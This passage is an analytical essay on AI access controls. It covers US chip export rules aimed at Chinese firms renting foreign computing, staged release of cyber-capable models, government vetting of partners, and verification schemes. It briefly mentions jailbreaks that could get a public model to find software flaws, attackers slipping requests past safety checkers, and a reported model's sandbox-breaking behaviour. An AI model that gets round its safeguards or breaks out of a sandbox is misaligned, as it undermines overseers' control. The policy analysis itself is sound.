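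The drafters tried to block the obvious ways around the threshold. Data centres that work as a pool count as one, even if only digital links connect them. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after it has the chips needs a licence then. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from another country who rents the computers to train a model for a Chinese company. Before a sale, the exporter must find out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew.

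The rule still has gaps. It does not apply to data centres in the United States, since nobody has exported their chips. It also exempts computing that only ranks or recommends products and content, as long as the supplier reports it to BIS and the system generates nothing new.

A second part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries unusually likely to let chips through to China, and may add others. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Exports there had required a licence since 2023, which may be why other law firms don't count it as new. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore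 receive chips without this licence, but a Malaysian company's data centre cannot.

A third part makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own advanced chips made abroad. It had emerged earlier that Huawei was getting chips made by TSMC by ordering them through intermediaries.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), shipments already in transit on 19 November can go ahead under the old terms if they arrive by 21 December, and the public can comment until 19 January.

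BIS also maintains that some of the earlier rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads this as including any data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "contestable". Applying this test to past rentals is also bad policy, because few companies in Kuala Lumpur could have guessed it in advance.

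### Competence, intent or diversion

| Test | What it mainly judges |
|---|---|
| Membership of the first tier (2025) | Intent, inferred from alliance with the United States |
| Cap of about 50,000 chips per country (2025) | Nothing about the country; it limits the cost of misjudging one |
| Security conditions for validated end users (2025) | Competence at preventing theft, and risk of diversion |
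| Promise not to abuse human rights (2025) | Intent |
| Headquarters in China or another listed place (2026) | Intent, inferred from nationality |
| Screening of a data centre's customers (2026) | Risk of diversion |
| Licence for five countries (2026) | Risk of diversion, and competence at enforcing export controls |

"Diversion" here means the transfer of controlled goods to unauthorized destinations, users or uses. The only competence the table covers is the ability to guard things. For the five countries, BIS will consider how effective each government's export controls are and how well that government works with American enforcement, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Malaysia could at least improve on these criteria.

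None of these tests assesses whether the company that gets the chips can train a powerful model safely, so a careless American developer can buy chips that a careful Chinese one is denied. Export controls on reactors have the same defect, but a reactor's buyer then has to satisfy its own country's nuclear regulator, and most countries have no comparable regulator for AI.

Safety may be only part of the reason for these restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule because it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The two aims can require the same policy, but a government that wants to stay ahead would restrict a harmless rival too. The US government's judgement of China's intent has also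 been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, which has the same score as an H100, to approved customers in China, provided the US government got 25 percent of the proceeds.

### What the chip rules have done so far

The best evidence on the November rule comes from anonymous sources inside Chinese companies. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next large model. One source expected the new rule to delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but a source there said the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its foreign computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until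 mid-2027.

These are forecasts made within days of the rule taking effect. The Moonshot forecast assumes the worst case, although BIS will consider licences individually and existing suppliers can continue until February. Neither company has confirmed the delays. GLM-5.5 was already due the month the rule started, so the rule can hardly explain why it was late in the first place.

Another measure, blocking distillation, probably explains part of that delay. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is cheaper than working everything out from scratch. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to detect and block this. One of the people familiar with Z.AI blamed these safeguards for part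 of the delay to GLM-5.5, and a source at Moonshot said they had slowed its work too. Moonshot has denied that its K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguished the effects of blocking distillation from those of restricting chips in comments to the American broadcaster VOA. Developers build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, and refine them in post-training, where another model's answers are most useful. Blocking distillation should therefore slow updates to existing models first, while a chip shortage should mostly delay the next large model. If he is right, the chip rule's main effect won't be visible until well into 2027, and it is too early to attribute November's delays to the rule.

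The two measures also differ in who applies them and how easily others can undermine them. American AI companies each block distillation of their own models. The source at Moonshot said the company had responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. This is a weakest-link problem, because developers will distill from whichever capable model is least protected.

A company that cannot use restricted chips in one country can look for computing power in another. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is now looking in Europe. The move may help less than it seems, because the licence requirement covers only five named countries, none of them in Europe, but the limit on serving Chinese customers applies worldwide. The Financial Times reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to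 the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. If so, hospitals and banks there, which were not the rule's target, will also have to wait for their chips.

Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. That range is too wide to show how well the controls were working, but even the lowest figure is thirteen times the number of H100s that the new threshold allows. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, one reason for the uncertainty is that BIS depends heavily on what buyers report about themselves, and an exporter generally can't see whether its customer passes the chips on. The paper calls export controls "speed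 bumps" and argues that their purpose is to give the United States more time.

China also makes its own AI chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA. He said that Chinese factories still can't supply enough computing power for training, and that it would become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run. Better model design is another substitute for restricted chips. By Z.AI's own assessment, its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, or weights, performs as well as models three or four times the size.

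Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but expects Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions after that. American secrecy after 1945 similarly led Britain to build its own nuclear weapons. The United States can threaten to cut off a company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but that threat will no longer work once the company trains on Huawei chips instead.

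### Are chips like uranium?

People who favour these controls often compare chips with uranium because both are scarce physical inputs to something dangerous. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and that a nuclear framework distracts from practical rules for each sector that uses AI.

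They are right that advanced chips have more general uses than enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few uses apart from weapons, naval reactors and some research reactors, so a country that goes without it loses little. A country without advanced chips loses some of its ability to develop medicines, translate its own languages and run its businesses. In the earlier rule for a single applicant, this means that b, the benefit lost by refusing, is large. The exemption for recommendation systems is meant to allow harmless uses, but such exemptions will always lag behind what people want to do with computers.

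Chips are more excludable than the critics allow, meaning that their holders can in practice keep them from others. Many countries have built centrifuges to enrich uranium, but nobody has done anything similar with the most advanced chips. Even China, with vast subsidies and many excellent engineers, has not caught up with TSMC. Most countries have almost no chance of building their own, though the chance is much higher for China, the main target of the controls.

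But a chip's owner can also rent its computing power to someone on another continent, and uranium can't be used remotely like this. Inspectors who knew where every chip was would still not know who was using them. The November rule exists because of this difference. Renting does give those restricting access one advantage, because the owner can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a country keeps any uranium it has enriched.

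A few kilograms of highly enriched uranium are not enough for a bomb, but roughly 25 kilograms are, so the value of a stockpile jumps at around that size. The value of a stock of chips rises gradually, because someone with half as many can, within limits, train the same model in about twice the time. No particular number of chips therefore marks the point of danger, and a figure like 12 million is an administrative choice. An imperfect barrier is also more useful for chips than for uranium, since a leak of a thousand chips is a minor problem and a leak of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is an emergency.

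The right threshold for chips also changes much faster than the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, 758 H100s could do what takes about 17,000 today. BIS would have to keep lowering its threshold to hold Chinese companies at the same level of capability, and each reduction would restrict more harmless customers.

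The comparison with uranium is weakest when it comes to copying. Uranium and chips are both hard to duplicate, but the model weights produced by training are easy to copy. A country that can't train a frontier model can steal one, or wait for someone to publish a similar one. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge whose product can be easily copied than like uranium. Chip controls still have some effect after a model leaks, because running it for millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, takes many chips.

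Finally, an inspector can take a sample of uranium and measure how enriched it is. The same chips can train a customer-service assistant one week and a tool for breaking into computer networks the next, and neither use leaves a physical trace. To tell the difference, an inspector would need records of what the chips computed, which companies consider trade secrets. Measuring enrichment has limits too, since a country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Still, the measurement gives inspectors a fact that all sides accept, even if they disagree about what it means, and AI has no equivalent yet.

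Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology also extend beyond uranium. Sophia Hatz's 2025 review, *Nuclear Analogies in AI Governance Research*, covers scholars who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. A lesson about how rivals negotiate, for example, could be sound even if chips and uranium had nothing in common.

### Proposals that keep the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts much of the nuclear comparison. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They want governments to track the location of each advanced chip, much as governments track material for bombs. Chips could help by checking their own location and shutting down where they aren't allowed.

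Besides restricting chips, the plan calls for much better protection of model weights against theft and for safeguards in the models themselves. This is a reasonable reply to the problem of copying, since it is possible to guard both the chips and the weights, but it does nothing about weights that a developer publishes on purpose.

Hendrycks and his co-authors direct their nonproliferation plan at terrorists and other rogue actors. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and they think the United States and China share a similar interest. But American chip rules are designed to hold back China, whose cooperation the plan would need, and a government under embargo has little reason to help enforce it on others.

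*Superintelligence Strategy* makes this worse by also predicting that great powers will deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, if necessary by bombing data centres. Under that threat, a government asked to declare the location of all its chips might think of Iran, whose declared nuclear sites were bombed, because the plan needs the same information to build trust and to choose targets.

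A proposed Secure Chips Agreement would address the complaint about tiers more directly by admitting states that accept inspection, a bargain similar to the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its great advantage over an American list is that a state could qualify through its own actions. Malaysia, which can't make itself one of the eighteen allies Washington favours, could qualify by opening its data centres to inspectors. It would then have a reason to accept inspection instead of looking for chips elsewhere.

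Inspectors should be able to count chips and check that they are still there, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. That would probably be enough to catch large-scale smuggling. It would not show who was renting the chips or what they were being used to train, so inspectors who only counted chips would miss the practice that led to the November rule. To detect it, they would need to see customer records and some evidence of what the chips had computed, which cloud companies would resist.

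The other difficulty is deciding who would be inspected. If inspection applied only to importers, the agreement would reproduce the division that Singh objected to, and the United States, which has much of the world's computing power, would be exempt from its own test. If it applied to everyone, foreign inspectors would need access to American data centres, including some that do military work. American and Chinese negotiators would face much the same argument over who goes first that the United States and the Soviet Union had over the Baruch plan in 1946.

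## Restricting who may use the most capable AI models

Chip controls affect who can train a frontier model, but most people who want to use one will never train one. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can choose each user individually. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use to break in). About 50 organisations got access through its Project Glasswing programme, and everyone else had to wait. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

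Both programmes use staged access, which means releasing a model, or its riskiest functions, first to selected users and later to more. This is milder than an export ban because many users who are refused at first can expect to get access later.

### From a capability test to a wider release

The developer first tests what the model can do. Anthropic says its model Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it was also the first model to complete both of the multi-stage simulated attacks that the British government's AI Security Institute tried it on. A simulation is only a rough guide to the danger, because the people guarding a real network may notice an attack and stop it.

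The developer then needs a threshold above which it won't release the model to everyone. OpenAI's top rating for cyber capabilities is "Critical", and in September 2026 its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, became its first to reach that level. Anthropic made the general release of models like Mythos Preview conditional on having safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and in May it said that no company had them. This condition reflects the danger better than a capability rating does, since a capable model is less dangerous if it reliably refuses attackers, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

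Next the developer chooses the recipients. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, it looked for ones whose software many others rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic therefore selected mainly for importance, and tested competence only through the security requirements each organisation had to meet before getting the model. OpenAI sorts customers more by the work they do. In August it split Daybreak into a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weak points, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

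Identity checks tie each account to a real person or organisation. Anthropic runs its checks through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A customer's tier determines which security tasks the model will do for them.

Monitoring has to continue after the checks, because an employee who passed them can later turn dishonest or lose a password. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to selected Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams After Model Finds 588* reports that requests sent from a customer's own software must by default come from networks OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also checks whether the model is doing only what the user is authorized to do.

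The last step is wider release. Anthropic widened access to its strongest cyber model in stages.

| 2026 | New users |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations, mostly American |
| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| August | Customers on the Enterprise plan, to scan their code and suggest repairs |
| October | Approved security professionals, in three tiers |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes an August compromise in which Enterprise customers can run the model inside a scanning tool, which gives them a list of flaws and suggested repairs but not unrestricted use of the model.

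By November both companies were holding back dangerous functions rather than whole models. Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for everyone and blocks risky requests in cybersecurity and most biology research, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes to verified organisations. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's public version of Astra also refuses advanced cyber requests.

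### The head start and the repairs

The argument for giving defenders a head start is that a model that finds flaws for a program's owner can also find them for an attacker. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage, because he needs only one flaw, while the owner has to fix all the serious ones and persuade users to install the fixes. Giving the owner the model a few months earlier reduces that advantage. Starting with the makers of popular software also makes sense, because one fix to a web browser protects everyone who installs it.

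The head start has to last long enough for the repairs. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had already reported on 5 May, four weeks after Glasswing began, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. Four weeks is much shorter than the 90 days software makers customarily get to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. The lead over attackers was probably longer than four weeks, because OpenAI also runs its models on its own computers and can refuse dangerous requests.

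The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that there was much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's experience is some evidence against his view. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. But both models were Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that Mythos was better than OpenAI's models.

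The clearest evidence that the head start led to repairs comes from Firefox. Anthropic also reports that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many repairs as usual. Both Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Palo Alto Networks have paid engineers who could start work the same day.

The results were much worse for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported the flaws it found to their maintainers.

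| Count | Flaws reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws, 22 May | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| All flaws, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| All flaws, about September | About 2,500 | 202 (8%) |

The figures for all flaws in May come from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. Anthropic pointed out at the time that many of the 90-day periods had only just begun and that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. By September, more than 90 days later, the first explanation was weaker. The last row comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which Garrity (2026) examined in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, about twice as many as the ledger, and Garrity could not reconcile the two.

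Anthropic had found more than 26,000 possible flaws by then but had reported only about a tenth of them, because people have to check each one first. Checking is necessary because the model's reports can be wrong. Among the flaws in the ledger that a maintainer had also rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, of which one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to design repairs.

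A weaker model that anyone could buy produced faster results. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mainly because they were working on their own code. This suggests that too few people were available to make repairs, so keeping Mythos exclusive for another few months would do little for a volunteer project with nobody free to work on them. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits pay for using the model to help write repairs, but not for a maintainer to review them.

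OpenAI has tried to reduce this work by sending maintainers a proposed repair with each of 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats a report that owners had repaired every flaw OpenAI found in a preview of the model, including hundreds in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. Other accounts mention only proposed repairs, and independent checks are scarce.

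These counts don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found. A list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous. In May Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported to anybody, and anyone who stole that list would have had a head start too.

### Executive Order 14409

Until June 2026, the companies chose their own partners. On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a role in choosing partners (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

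The order told agencies to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models qualify. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. This doesn't explain why the threshold should also be secret.

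Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, it should let a developer do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model.
- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who then get early access, mainly to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

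The government gets its 30 days before the partners' head start, which could delay repairs at companies like Mozilla by a month. An agency that breaks into foreign networks would also have the model before almost any defender outside the government. The order asks agencies to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear who would pay.

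An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the final order, the section on model release cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could therefore refuse to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap. But this limit applies only to that section. The government kept its other legal powers, including export control, and used them ten days later.

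### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. His letter, which the British defence think tank RUSI quotes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

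Anthropic shut both models down for everyone but kept its older models available. Separating users by nationality would have been very difficult because Anthropic couldn't see who was behind each request. Many companies had built the models into their own software, which staff of many nationalities used. According to National Law Review (2026), this was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

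The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone could use one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities. A reliable jailbreak would have been a serious problem, because only the safeguards separated the public model from the restricted one. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence.

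At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director to object, according to The National. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters on a call that he had reviewed an analysis of the research by Amazon and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He added that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the directive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The comparison with other models was his best argument, since a ban does little if an attacker can do the same thing with another model. But he was relying on work by Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic and provides much of its computing power.

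The episode lasted 18 days. The restrictions were partly eased on 26 June, amid reports of progress towards letting a limited group use the models again. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns.

Eighteen days is a quick review for an emergency measure, but nationality was a poor basis for deciding who could use the model. A jailbreak that worked for a foreign criminal would also work for an American one, and the directive shut out a Canadian engineer whose job was to make the model safer. The directive also failed several of the tests for a defensible restriction, since Lutnick had published no criteria beforehand and Anthropic said it hadn't seen detailed evidence.

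The government was not a neutral judge of Anthropic either, since the two were already in court. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about using AI in war, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. This doesn't prove the directive was retaliation, and the government soon restricted OpenAI as well. But the dispute gave officials more reason than usual to explain their evidence.

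### Choosing trusted partners

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, only about 20 customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The government had approved each customer, and OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross its risk threshold, so officials were stricter than the developer. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a temporary step but said that such a process should not become the normal way to release models.

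Three weeks later CNBC reported that the government was deciding which companies could join Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, describes a new programme, Gold Eagle, that would give one central government body authority over partners' access to new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic had lost two models by order in June, so other companies might well doubt that they were free to refuse.

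Officials presented the finished framework to large AI companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its employees' access.

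The framework exempts open-weight models. A voluntary American review could hardly bind Chinese developers anyway, but the exemption gives every developer an incentive to avoid the review by publishing its weights, which nobody can take back once they are released.

The secrecy drew complaints from people who disagree about how strict AI rules should be. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules and objected that only technology companies knew what the current ones said. Adam Thierer, who generally wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". John Coleman, a lawyer at the free speech group FIRE, asked which factors officials were using to decide who could have the models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports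 that by September membership was in great demand, but hardly anyone outside the administration understood how a company could qualify.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers who wanted the model would learn from a public list of partners whose computers to break into. But the government could publish its criteria without naming the partners, and a rejected hospital could then find out what to improve.

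The government also lacks a strong independent body to make the technical judgement. Its civilian testing centre for AI, part of the Commerce Department, has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that former officials said in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear officials will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led system.

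In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. A separate agreement between the White House and the main AI companies has moved faster, but the deadlines set on 3 December concern outside auditors, board committees and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They don't settle who can use the models. A security team now applies to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 or to OpenAI for GPT-6 Cyber, and may not know how much say the government has in the decision.

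### Who is left out

Foreign allies have had uneven access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and later models before their release. But Glasswing's first partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026), and the June directive treated a British bank's staff the same as anyone from China. The G7 governments have held talks on trusted partners, but in October *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Allies that can lose access to a model overnight have a reason to pay for a second supplier, even if its models are worse.

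Small firms can apply for verified access, but only on a paid plan, and the application takes staff time that a three-person company may not have. Nolan reports that small AI developers fear customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, which would favour the few companies that were present when officials explained the rules.

Volunteer software maintainers received the model's findings before most of them could use the model. This gave them extra work, and they had little say in how fast it arrived. A maintainer who could run the model could at least choose which part of the code to check first.

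Poorer states face the same attacks as rich ones and mostly use the same software. They benefit when Mozilla repairs Firefox, if people install the update. But a foreign software company has no reason to scan the tax system that a small government commissioned from a local firm. Anthropic's 150 additional partners were in more than 15 countries, which leaves most of the world's governments relying on repairs by others. Old systems that no one updates can even become less safe, because attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw.

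An excluded country can later gain access, as India did. Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide, and the June expansion included India. In November Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026). It didn't disclose its tier. Nasscom's letter may or may not have made the difference, but a country without a large software industry has no comparable association to write for it.

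These exclusions do harm, but giving everyone the unrestricted model would also give it to criminals. In poorer countries, criminals might benefit more than defenders, at least for a while, because a criminal can use a flaw the day he finds it, while an understaffed ministry may take months to repair it. Anthropic's figures support this worry, since even willing maintainers could not keep up with repairs.

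The worry is much weaker once attackers have a good substitute. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier already leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In Commey's model, too, a restriction can delay defenders longer than attackers. The researchers aren't neutral, because they want more access for themselves, and the models attackers can download may still be much worse than Mythos 5.2. Developers could settle part of the question by regularly testing the best open-weight models on the same tasks as the restricted ones, and could loosen a restriction once the open-weight models catch up.

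In the meantime, scanning tools are less dangerous and give an honest small organisation most of what it needs. A hospital needs to know which of its systems to fix, and doesn't need a model that will write a working attack. OpenAI's $1 billion programme of subsidies for government agencies and essential services with little money is a sensible way to widen access, though the money won't help a hospital that has no one to install the fixes.

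### Access for verified users

A developer that knows more about its users can refuse fewer of their requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) notes that the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask how antibodies recognise a virus. A model given only the question has to refuse both or answer both, and any explanation the user adds could be a lie.

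Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and decide what proof users must provide for each. Basic biology would be open to everyone, a moderately risky laboratory technique would require proof of identity, and the riskiest material would require a biosafety certificate. The system would check the category of each answer before showing it to the user. If the user lacked the right proof, the system would refuse and explain how to get verified. In doubtful cases, it might answer but keep a detailed record.

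This would also make it harder to split a dangerous request into many innocent-looking questions, because the system would refuse the sensitive ones by default. Wybitul argues that honest users need not lose anything if developers start with requests they now refuse from everyone, because those users would gain the option of getting verified. That is right as long as the checks keep out nearly all attackers, since every attacker who passes them gains the same access.

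The proposal depends on sorting answers correctly, and Wybitul considers three methods:

- The developer could train a separate model for each level of access. This is very secure, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, but it would mean training and maintaining dozens of models.
- It could store each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of one model and switch that part on only for verified users. Nobody has shown that this works.
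- It could use a second program to check the answers. Developers already do this, but the checker is often less capable than the model, so a clever attacker can get things past it.

Checkers also block some requests from honest users. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says the safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are right, roughly half of the earlier blocks prevented no harm.

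Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of requests. But the burden would be concentrated among the few people who ask about pathogens regularly, such as virologists.

Verification also produces errors, because an identity document shows who someone is but not what they intend. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them plan to misuse it. A screen that catches nine of those ten and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest applicants would turn away about 500 honest people and still admit one attacker. About 98 percent of the people it rejected would be honest. These numbers are invented, but the proportion will be similar wherever attackers are rare among applicants, so a quick and cheap appeal would help far more honest people than attackers. Monitoring is still needed after the check because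 some attackers can pass it.

Some honest people would fail for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Wybitul acknowledges that biosafety certificates aren't available in every country and suggests that developers manually review applicants from countries without them until local authorities can help. Otherwise, good researchers in those countries would be shut out because of where they live, much like an Indian company in the first weeks of Glasswing.

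The loss of privacy is a bigger problem than the inconvenience of showing a passport, because the developer can now link a name to every sensitive question. According to Anthropic, its verification programme in July required customers to let the company retain their data. Companies that normally had an agreement against retention could set up a separate workspace for this. Retained records help investigators after an attack, but they are also valuable to a thief, since a security firm's questions can reveal which of its clients have unrepaired flaws. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that conceal personal details, but an investigator would need those details.

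In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Graham Helton compares these checks with the rules that make banks identify their customers. Helton points out that American law made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money, and that banks could not escape liability by deliberately not looking. Similar liability would give AI companies a strong reason to check carefully. But banks also dropped honest customers in poor countries because checking them cost more than their business was worth, and AI companies could do the same. A liability law would therefore need to protect companies that had done the required checks, or they would find it safest to refuse anyone unfamiliar.

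## Relying on precautions by every AI developer and user

Most AI models never go through a programme like Glasswing or Daybreak. Anyone with enough money and chips can train a model, and almost anyone can use one, so outsiders depend on each developer and user to take care. Developers publish safety frameworks, in which they promise certain safeguards if their models become dangerous. Outside evaluators check some of these promises, and a few laws make parts of them compulsory. Banks, hospitals and laboratories can also prepare for attackers who have a capable model, whatever precautions its developer takes.

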